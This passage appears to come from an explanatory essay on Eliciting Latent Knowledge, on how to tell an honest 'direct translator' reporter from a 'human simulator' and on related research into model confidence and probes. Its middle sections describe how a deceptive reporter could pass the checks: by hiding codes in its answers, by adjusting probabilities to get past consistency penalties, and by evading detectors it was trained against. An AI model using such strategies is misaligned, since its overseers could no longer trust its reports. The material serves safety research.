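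*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero, while the extrapolation method tends to overestimate. The paper's own method splits a rare event into stages. For example, a probability of one in 10,000 could be split into four successive steps of one in ten, each easy to measure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger models by repeatedly shifting effort to half-finished texts that look likely to end in the rare event.

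All of these methods need a precise rule for recognising the event in the output, such as "the picture goes black" rather than "someone tampered with the camera". They make the predictor's probability easier to estimate, but checking that probability against real outcomes takes as many nights as before.

### A predictor that learned from human writing

ARC's predictor learns from camera footage, whereas a predictor trained on text learns partly from what people choose to mention. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that "a person dying" is more likely to appear in text than "a person breathing", though breathing is far more common. This mismatch is called *reporting bias*.

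*This better be interesting* (Rohde, Hoek and colleagues, 2022) separates how probable a situation is from how likely someone is to mention it if it happens. How often a situation appears in text depends on the product of the two. If robberies happen on 0.1% of nights, and people write about 90% of those nights but only 0.1% of quiet ones, then nights with robberies make up 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.000999), or about 47%, of the nights that anyone describes.

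People seem to allow for this when they listen. In one of Rohde and colleagues' experiments, 90 participants guessed whether a sentence about a man's T-shirts would end with 21, a typical number, or 29. They preferred 21 if the sentence reported what his neighbour *thinks*, but split about evenly if it reported what she *announced*. In another experiment, participants expected less typical numbers when the neighbour spoke unprompted than when she was answering a question. A predictor trained on text would have to learn a similar correction to estimate how often things really happen.

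A larger training set doesn't supply that correction by itself. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on pictures with captions. People rarely write captions about what is absent, and the researchers estimated that only about 0.1% of captions in one collection of web images used negation to describe the picture. These models did poorly at negation, counting and spatial relations, and more data and bigger models didn't fix this. Asking people to write down what they would normally leave out did help. Similarly, hardly anyone in a vault writes "nobody touched the camera today".

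Reporting bias can conceal a simulator. If the predictor and the simulated owner both got their odds of a much-publicised camera fault from the same news stories, those odds will match, leaving no gap for the test to detect. A direct translator will also look human, because it faithfully repeats odds that came from people. Some developers add human expectations on purpose. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a language model's forecasts using human ones, which may improve the forecasts but makes them a poor standard for this test.

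The best protection is a predictor trained on records that a machine makes whether or not anything interesting happens, such as a camera's log. If the owner has only a text-trained predictor, the owner needs to check its odds for dull and newsworthy events separately against such a log, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out in an overall calibration score.

### When a gap can still be interpreted

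For an observable event, a gap is good evidence of simulation if people and the predictor clearly disagree, the predictor has a good record on similar events, its odds don't come from human reports, and there are enough cases to measure the difference. The five invented events from the regression example vary a lot on these points. The number of cases below assumes that the predictor's probability is correct.

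| Event | Predictor | People | Cases for 5 bits | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond looks safe, given property X | 50% | 2% | 3 | Good, since people are confidently wrong |
| Picture goes black after a flicker | 20% | 1% | 9 | Good, if the log supports the 20% |
| Camera develops a much-publicised fault | 2% | 10% | 68 | Doubtful if the predictor learned from news stories |
| Guard appears on time | 90% | 90% | No number is enough | None |
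| A delivery van blocks the view | 10% | 60% | 7 | Good, and people err in the other direction |

The most useful events are therefore those that the predictor rates as fairly likely and people rate as nearly impossible, or the reverse, rather than the rarest events.

Hidden facts remain harder to test, and they are where ARC's kind of simulator differs from a direct translator. The owner can check calibration, collect pairs of outcomes and count cases only for events that someone can eventually observe. A predictor that is well calibrated about blackouts may still be badly calibrated about tampering. Asking repeatedly about states that share a video avoids this problem, because it works without an observed outcome or the right probability. It requires only states in which the fact is definitely true or false.

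## How a human simulator could pass the test

A reporter could pass every check described so far and still be a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for such cases by treating their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The breaker only has to show that the situation is possible, not that it is likely. Most of the deceptive reporters below come from this game, so they limit what passing the test can prove, but they don't show how often real training would produce such reporters.

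### Honest about some hidden facts

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) standard human simulator already matches the predictor on observable events. A mixed reporter could also answer correctly about some hidden facts. ARC's review of contest entries explains how training might produce one. Some contestants proposed training a reporter for each of a series of gradually stronger predictors. Direct translation might be the easiest way to answer for the weakest predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small change to stay honest.

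The plan can fail when a predictor gains a new way of forecasting. Suppose an early predictor tracks whole objects and a later one also tracks atoms. The atoms may have little influence on its forecasts at first, but a direct translator would already need a new method for finding a diamond among them. If imitating a person is simpler, training may add a human simulator for whatever the predictor represents as atoms, while the reporter still translates whatever it represents as objects.

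If a guard checked the vault each morning, this reporter would report ordinary thefts correctly. Staged tampering might not expose it either, since people can't stage an attack they don't understand. But the reporter switches based on how the predictor represents a fact, not on whether anyone plans to check it, so surprise inspections after the AI system carries out its own plans have some chance of catching it.

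### Simulating a better-informed person

The person a reporter simulates may be far more thorough than the owner, as in the example of the hundred software weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which AI assistants could teach the person who stages the attacks and labels the results. A simulator of an unaided person would then make mistakes in training, so training might instead produce a simulator of a person as well informed as the assistants could make them with the available computing power.

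Christiano and colleagues doubt that this person would know everything the predictor does, because training a model to predict something can take far fewer resources than getting people to understand it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train.

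A better-informed person is harder to tell apart from the predictor. Suppose the person learns that property X often leads to tampering, and raises their estimate of the chance of tampering from 1% to 40%. They then expect the diamond to look safe about 41% of the time, compared with the predictor's 50%. If it looks safe, their surprisal is 1.3 bits instead of 5.6. It takes about 210 nights on average to collect five bits of evidence favoring 50% over 41%, whereas three nights were enough when the person said 2%. After seeing a safe-looking picture, this person is nearly certain of tampering, as the predictor is.

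In such cases the reporter's answers are almost right, so it hardly matters that it is simulating someone. The danger is still an attack that relies on physics the person doesn't know, because the owner would get no warning of it from good results on attacks that people understand.

Some contestants proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly well-informed and careful evaluators, hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter might instead simulate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still fallible. Labelling each answer with the evaluator who gave it would help, since a reporter that always simulated one excellent evaluator would not reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. But the reporter might then learn how the training answers were produced, which would not reliably predict the answers of an evaluator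 who supplied none of them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries a small version of this idea. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. During training, a label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, which determined how much the model was rewarded for approving wrong answers. The model was then given a label for an evaluator with no suggestibility, stricter than any in training. Its false approval rate was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's habit of agreeing. The result shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a stricter evaluator, but one-digit addition involves no facts beyond people's understanding.

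### Inventing the hidden details

If 100 predictor states share a video, asking the reporter about each state twice catches a simulator that uses only the video. But the Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that can pass this check by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a random choice. This reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then uses the seed to select one.

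Suppose the predictor and the person both consider tampering 50% likely. This reporter outputs "tampering" for about 50 of the 100 states, and it repeats its answers exactly because the same state always gives the same seed. A direct translator would produce the same pattern, but the simulator's answers are unrelated to which states actually involve tampering.

Checking the facts would expose a reporter that invents details. If a guard opened the vault after each of 20 such nights, the reporter would be right about half the time, and its chance of getting all 20 right would be about one in a million. For facts that nobody can check, contestants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI model with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Invented details should be less useful than true ones.

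The reporter could get around this by hiding a code in its answers. The simplest codes use choices of wording, which the owner can prevent by allowing only a few fixed answers. A more sophisticated code uses facts that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The owner can avoid irrelevant questions, but the video may also leave open relevant facts, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such a code may take too much computation to be practical, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this kind of code could defeat.

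### Learning to satisfy consistency checks

ARC's inconsistency penalty applies to patterns such as the strange correlation between tampering and a successful defence in the vault example. A reporter could learn to adjust its probabilities to avoid this penalty.

| What happened | Human simulator | Adjusted simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering and successful defence | 0.25% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
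| Tampering only | 25% | 20.7% | 48.5% |
| Successful defence only | 25% | 20.7% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50.5% |

The adjusted simulator gives each event a total probability of 29.3%. Since 29.3% of 29.3% is 8.6%, the two events now look independent. The diamond still looks safe half the time, so the forecast for the camera hasn't changed. But the simulator gives a successful defence a 29% chance, while the direct translator gives it 1%.

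These adjusted figures are invented, but they follow a method that Christiano and colleagues sketch:

1. Work out what a person would believe.
2. Find a property of the plan, such as X, that would make the person's beliefs about two other facts suspiciously correlated.
3. Find out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the camera will show a certain picture in such cases, which determines the direction of the correlation.
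4. Shift the answers the other way without changing the forecast for the camera, then repeat for other properties.

The third step could take a lot of compute, because it seems to require running the predictor on several situations to see where people go wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an *intermediate model*, somewhat better than the person's but far smaller than the predictor, could find the same errors with much less compute. In their example, the person's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take one 500,000th as much as a single run of the predictor. In the vault example, the intermediate model might resemble an engineer's knowledge of memory chips, which is enough to show that people underestimate the effect of X.

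Christiano and colleagues call their overall argument "very far from watertight". They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. It is much less clear whether cheating takes little computation. People could compare the reporter's answers across a vast number of combinations of situations, and if they chose these at random, the reporter couldn't prepare for just a few. Answering honestly might then require the least computation. The intermediate model also has to detect people's errors. Where it makes the same error as people, the strange correlation remains, so the owner should concentrate on plans whose results surprise even experts.

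A limit on computing time can favour simulating a human observer, even though the simulation itself takes computation. In another of ARC's examples, a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but working out whether the robber steals it takes longer. A reporter under pressure to be quick could therefore learn to answer "safe" as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

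### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues proved a general result about reporters of this kind. In their model, an agent observes some facts, answers a question about another fact, and receives a reward if its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. They define the main terms as follows:

- An answer is *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. It can still be false, as when a football referee trusts a linesman who has made a mistake.
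- An agent is *robustly capable* in a set of situations if it earns the highest expected reward possible in all of them. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams at "no wind", and the agent learns of this. If its reward depends on the real weather, it has to stop repeating the gauge's reading and work out the wind from other measurements.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. The human simulator is one example.

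If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and is always right, but would miss subtle faults in code that the agent will see later. The proof compares an agent that aims to give the true answer with one that aims to give the engineer's answer. These answers are the same during training, so both agents are robustly capable there. On the later code, the agent that copies the engineer calls faulty code correct even when it thinks a fault is more likely. If the training method doesn't distinguish between robustly capable agents, it may produce either one. Adding more correct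 labels of the same kind doesn't change this, because both agents already earn the full reward.

The theorem assumes that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables, which sets aside the problem of translating between different models of the world. It also assumes that the evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training. The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it usually will. The assumption of indifference matters most, because the theorem doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours honest agents. ARC's penalties are attempts to find such a method.

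Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty also leaves out confidence. In the earlier Game of Life example, the direct translator gives a glider a 60% chance and the human simulator gives it 86%. If asked for a best guess, both say there is a glider, so both answers are honest by this definition. A confidence test can detect this difference, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proof's reasoning does seem to extend to probabilities, though. If the evaluator's probabilities matched the agent's throughout training, feedback on them couldn't separate the two aims either. But exact agreement about probabilities is rarer than agreement about the most likely answer, so asking for probabilities should create more opportunities to tell the agents apart during training.

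The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a test that reads probabilities from inside the predictor. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings for future research. Such a test is of limited use to the vault's owner, however, who can't read the predictor's probabilities for the hidden facts that ARC's simulator gets wrong.

### Auditing a reporter or training it on the test

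The owner might use the confidence test only to accept or reject finished reporters, or might also penalise a confidence gap during training. Matt MacDermott's post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) explains why this choice matters. Suppose 10% of training attempts produce direct translators and the rest produce human simulators, and a test passes 90% of the translators and 10% of the simulators. Out of 100 reporters, nine translators and nine simulators pass, so a reporter that passes has a 50% chance of being a translator.

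Now suppose the owner trains every reporter to pass. If a small adjustment would let a failing simulator pass, training will probably make that adjustment. All 100 reporters then pass, but still only about 10% are translators, so the test no longer helps identify them.

In the confidence test, a forecast simulator shows a gap on observable events, but it could remove the gap by copying the predictor's forecast of the video and simulating a person's reaction to it. It would then be ARC's kind of simulator, which is no more honest about hidden facts and is harder to detect.

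Rejecting finished reporters works less well when translators are rare or the test is weak. MacDermott notes that if only 1% of reporters are translators and they are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance to just 2%. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that keeping a test out of training isn't always best. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

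odds of a translator after a pass = odds before × P(pass | translator) / P(pass | simulator)

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Suppose that training on the test made it useless, with a ratio of 1, but also raised the share of translators to 60%. A finished reporter would then have a 60% chance of being honest, compared with 50% after a pass in the original example. The owner would need good reason to expect such an improvement, because the test could no longer confirm it.

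The reply also points out that training attempts aren't independent. If several fail, the owner should suspect that the approach rarely produces translators. Suppose the true share of translators is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, which still averages 10%. If five reporters fail and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is a translator is about 38%, not 50%. Five failures wouldn't be unusual, since only 18% of reporters pass on average.

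Experiments with other tests suggest that the effect of training on a test depends on the details of training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models quickly learned to evade a fixed probe, but that training against continually updated probes made a model more honest and left dishonesty detectable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which a probe stayed largely reliable when developers used its score in training, as long as the training method couldn't trace the score back through the probe to the model's internal activity. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can produce either result, and describes it as safest when the detector is accurate and the model has to stay close to an honest one. These results show that training on a test doesn't always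 make it unreliable, though they don't provide a probe for facts that people can't label.

The owner can also use some checks in training and save others for the finished reporter. The saved checks should differ in kind from the training checks, because a reporter that has learned to remove one strange correlation may have learned to remove others like it. Christiano and colleagues would also train several reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them mentioned tampering. An alarm that a person wouldn't have raised is unlikely to come from a human simulator. Selecting reporters for agreeing with each other would be much less useful, since similar simulators also agree.

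### Looking for the cause of a safe-looking picture

The owner might be able to detect tampering without asking a reporter by examining the predictor's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at *why* the predictor expects a safe-looking picture. The owner first finds the usual explanation for this forecast in cases where the diamond really was safe. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but only because the robber made the fake to match. The usual explanation no longer applies, so the system raises an alarm.

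The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the same contrast for sensor readings in general. The readings normally form a coherent picture because they reflect a coherent world, but after tampering they do so because someone designed a convincing fiction. A reporter that imitates people perfectly wouldn't help the robber, because this method doesn't use the reporter's answers.

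The method depends on a precise definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet have. The center also thinks there is a good chance that finding the explanations will prove impossible. An alarm would show only that the cause was unusual, so a harmless change, such as a new type of camera, might set it off.

Some contestants suggested inspecting the reporter instead, searching it for calculations that resemble a model of human reasoning. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could contain such a model in scrambled form, which would work just as well but be extremely hard to recognise. If simulating people is much simpler than direct translation, even a scrambled simulator could be simpler than a direct translator, so a preference for simple reporters wouldn't rule it out.

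## What experiments on language models show

Nobody appears to have run the full confidence test on a reporter, but experiments on language models bear on several of the claims behind it. A language model learns to predict text by giving every possible next word a probability. People can also ask it how confident it is. Its word probabilities are like the predictor's forecasts, and its replies are like the reporter's answers, although a single network produces both.

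### Stated and internal confidence

The test needs a reporter whose stated confidence reflects the probability it has worked out. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans gave early evidence that training can produce this. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer arithmetic questions and add a confidence such as "90%" or "high". Its stated confidence was well calibrated, and remained moderately so on types of question that differed from the training examples. GPT-3 couldn't have achieved this by copying how sure people sound, because its abilities were unlike theirs. It did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse than them on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7.

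Lin and colleagues also noted that a model could be calibrated but dishonest if it imitated a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it didn't share. Such a model would be a human simulator, and a calibration check alone wouldn't catch it.

Models without this special training do much worse. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 openly available models on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model had given to the answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

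Developers usually train language models further to follow instructions. After this instruction tuning, both a model's answer probabilities and its ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which partly explains why the correlation between them is weak. But the instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated. Their ratings differed from their accuracy by an average of 28.7 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for models without the tuning. Remarks in the prompt, such as criticism or approval, raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities.

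*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests what the ratings measure instead. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and either passed it on to an imaginary user or withheld it. Each confidence measure was scored by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. In four models, the answer probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while ratings on a labelled scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. The ratings predicted whether the model would pass the answer on better than they predicted whether it was right, typically by 0.13, while the answer probabilities predicted both about equally well. The ratings showed the same pattern in four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

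Stated confidence is more than a noisy copy of the word probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that information about confidence appeared in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B straight after its answer, before the request for a rating, and that the model retrieved this information when the request came. Replacing the activity at that point with activity from a less confident case lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. The stored information also accounted for differences in stated confidence that the word probabilities couldn't explain. It seems to include some evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

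A model may hold a better estimate of its accuracy than either number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right and another to predict its stated confidence. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. They then used the accuracy reading to adjust the models' stated confidence, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7 in three small models.

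They also found that when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy pointed in opposite directions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in GPT-4o's answers to physics questions written by people with or studying for PhDs. When GPT-4o gave its confidence with each answer, it got 43% right and its average calibration error was 43 points. When the researchers asked it separately how many of ten questions it could answer, its accuracy was 41% and the error was 21 points. An owner should therefore ask the reporter for its confidence in a separate question.

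These experiments support the claim that people can read a useful probability from inside a model, at least for questions whose answers they can check. They give much less support to the claim that a model's stated confidence reports that probability.

### Human habits in stated confidence

A reporter can also look human simply because of the numbers it prefers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. For every model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 answered 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. The preference for round numbers persisted on unusual scales such as 0 to 73.

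This habit damages the regression described earlier, which uses log-odds. Suppose a reporter says 95% whenever its internal probability is between 85% and 99%. The true log-odds range from 1.7 to 4.6, but the owner always sees 2.9. At low probabilities, a reporter that prefers multiples of five has to report both 2% and 0.1% as 0% or 5%.

Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when given on a scale from 0 to 20. But each step on that scale covers five percentage points, so it doesn't help with rare events. Christiano and colleagues proposed counting a reporter's yes-or-no answers over many sampled states, which avoids the problem because the reporter never has to give a number.

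Round numbers aren't good evidence that a reporter is simulating an observer. Dai and Wang suggest that models may favour certain numbers partly because those numbers are common in their training text, and a direct translator built from a language model would favour them too. Words such as "unlikely" are complicated evidence for a similar reason. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models turned such words into numbers much as people do, but the models' prior beliefs about a statement distorted the result.

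Language models share people's tendency to be too sure of their answers, but the degree of overconfidence can differ. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five models yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. The people answered 66% correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

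People who were completely sure of an answer were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o when it was completely sure. But for every 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while GPT-4o's and o1's fell by about 25. When people thought they were guessing, they did slightly better than chance.

The most relevant result for this test is the correlation of only 0.08 between people's and the models' average confidence on the same questions. The models were overconfident, but mostly not about the questions people felt sure of. This supports the claim that people and models assign different probabilities. It also means that an owner can't identify a human simulator by its general overconfidence, since a simulator should be overconfident about the same events as the person it imitates.

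A model can also imitate a stereotype of a person. Xu and colleagues told three models to answer as a layman or as an expert. The models expressed less confidence as a layman and more as an expert, but their accuracy hardly changed. They imitated how sure such people might sound, but not what they know. A human simulator in the vault would have to imitate both, so a researcher can't get one for an experiment just by telling a model to play a role.

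### Surprisal and reading times

Researchers can use reading times to compare people's expectations with a model's over thousands of words. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect, so a model's surprisal for each word predicts reading times to some extent. Better predictions suggest that the model's expectations more closely match the readers'.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, calculated surprisal with 17 models from three families and compared it with the reading times of 181 people reading short stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. Within every family, the smallest model fit the reading times best and each larger one fit worse, even though the larger models predicted the text better. The error grew with size especially at names, nouns and adjectives, where the text was more predictable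 to large models than to readers.

A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), found that most models matched human readers best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and became less human-like with further training. Modern models train on far more text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) notes that Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion tokens, whereas an English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by age 12.

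Oh and Linzen think much of the difference comes from memory. If a sentence begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model can predict "Tupelo", but many readers never learned the fact or have forgotten it. Large models can also recall exact words from many pages earlier, so they predict repeated names and phrases better than people do.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose another explanation. A reader's eyes often move on before the brain has fully combined a word with everything before it, so reading times may depend on simpler expectations. In data from 470 readers, how common a word is, by itself or after the previous word, generally correlated more strongly with reading times than statistics about longer sequences did. The language models they studied also fitted reading times best at about the stage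 of training when their predictions were most like these simple statistics.

Whichever explanation is right, the evidence supports the claim that people and a capable predictor disagree. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) says this research suggests that models' probabilities become less human-like as the models grow, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models' probabilities are also worse at predicting brain scans. The disagreement is useful because it can come from knowledge that people lack. A large model assigns "Tupelo" a high probability because it has learned a fact that many readers don't know, just as the vault's predictor assigns a safe-looking picture a high probability because it has learned what property X does.

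More human-like expectations may still be present inside a large model. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the last one produces its prediction. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes earlier research that calculated surprisal from every layer of 30 models. Surprisal from the middle layers fitted several measures of reading time better than surprisal from the last layer. The researchers chose the best layer for each set of data and didn't check the result on new data, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, a reporter with access to the predictor's internal state might find something like a person's expectations already there, which would make simulating a person easier.

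However, reading time is a poor substitute for a stated probability. Consider the sentence "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) with 2,000 readers. They took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words in such sentences than in versions that began "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher for the ambiguous version. In ordinary text, each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted delay was about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

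Timkey and colleagues tested whether the model does better because it can consider more possible readings of the sentence at once than a person can. They used models that track grammatical structure explicitly, and limited them to as few as one reading at a time. The predicted delay grew but remained far too small, even when the researchers removed the correct reading altogether. They suggest that people spend extra time working out a new structure for the sentence. This fits the experiments in which a power cut made a silent alarm less surprising, because in both cases people react to how hard an event is to make sense of as well as to how improbable it is. An owner who wants people's probabilities should therefore ask for them rather than estimate them from visible surprise.

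### Models that copy errors and methods for getting past them

The reading experiments don't include a reporter that deliberately repeats human mistakes. Mallen and colleagues came closer to building one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), where they trained language models to make systematic errors in some contexts but not in others. These models are useful because the researchers know which answers are wrong and what triggers the errors. But the errors follow a rule that the researchers chose, while a human simulator would have to learn what mistakes people make and how confident they are.

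More recent work tests ways of getting true answers from a model when people can't label the cases that matter. Some methods use no labels. In one, a probe scores the model's activity when a question ends in "Yes" and when the same question ends in "No", and training rewards the probe for making the two scores opposite and confident. Other methods train a probe on easy questions that people can label, in the hope that it will also work on harder ones.

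A probe based on consistency can pick out what the owner believes instead of what is true, because both can pass the consistency check. An owner who thinks the diamond is safe also thinks it isn't gone.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the methods under difficult conditions. In one test, each method had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the methods judged statements from a fact-checking website. Nearly all sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements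 were true.

This weakens the claim that the owner can find out what probability the predictor assigns to a hidden fact. If a probe picks up what someone believes about the diamond, its reading will match a human simulator's answers, so the owner might conclude that the simulator was honest.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets with few or no bad examples, as there would be if tampering with the vault were rare. The task was to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only one method scored above 0.75 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier for confidence. This was a probe trained only on easy labelled statements, so the imbalance didn't affect it. It scored 0.87 on a large model and 0.67 on a smaller one.

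The last test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as a typically liberal or conservative opinion. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions, because the opinions have no agreed answer. The researchers measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean a method was about as confident about opinions as about maths, and every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%. Some of these methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so testing them on maths alone would not reveal the problem. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, but an owner who asked about something to which the predictor has no definite answer might also get a confident score and mistake it for a real probability.

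### Forecasts that can be scored

News forecasts are the closest existing match to the comparison the test needs, because people and models can both give probabilities and the outcomes eventually become known. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* uses 11,355 questions from Metaculus, where people publish forecasts, and Polymarket, where they bet on events. The researchers trained a small language model to adjust the probabilities stated by larger ones. They trained one version only on outcomes and another on both outcomes and the spread of human forecasts, such as whether people agreed or were divided.

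The table shows results on 1,614 later questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average human forecast scored 0.061.

| Model | Stated forecast | Adjusted using outcomes | Adjusted using outcomes and human forecasts |
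|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

The stated forecasts were overconfident, and most of the improvement came from using outcomes to correct this. Human forecasts gave a small further improvement and, in all four cases, moved the models' predictions closer to the spread of human opinion.

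These scores put a lower limit on how far people and models disagreed. The square root of a Brier score is a forecaster's typical error, and two forecasts whose typical errors differ can't be identical:

typical gap between forecasts ≥ |√(model's score) − √(people's score)|

For Claude Sonnet 4's stated forecasts, this is 0.382 − 0.247, or about 13.5 percentage points. Even the best adjusted version must have differed from people by at least 10.7 points. (The typical gap here is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large differences.)

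The people in this comparison probably had an advantage. The Polymarket figures pool prices from each market's opening to its close, so they reflect late news, while all the models' knowledge ended before the test period began. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and in Metaculus's 2026 comparisons the leading bots roughly matched professional forecasters.

When the scores are equal, the lower limit is zero, but people and models may still disagree. Suppose a bot gives two events probabilities of 100% and 50%, a professional forecaster gives them 50% and 100%, and both events happen. Both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.125, yet they differ by 50 percentage points on each event.

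Equal scores are more of a problem if the predictor knows everything people know and always gives the correct probability in the light of what it knows. In that case:

people's score − predictor's score = average of (people's forecast − predictor's forecast)²

Equal scores would then mean identical forecasts, and the test would have no differences to use. But forecasts can differ considerably even when the scores are close. If people's forecasts were 10 percentage points away from the predictor's on every question, their score would be only 0.01 worse.

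The claim that people and the predictor disagree is therefore weaker for public events and skilled forecasters than it was when models lagged far behind. An owner can't tell from overall scores whether they disagree, and should compare their forecasts event by event. Professional forecasters are also a demanding standard, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker may still differ greatly from a predictor that only matches the professionals.

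### The missing experiment

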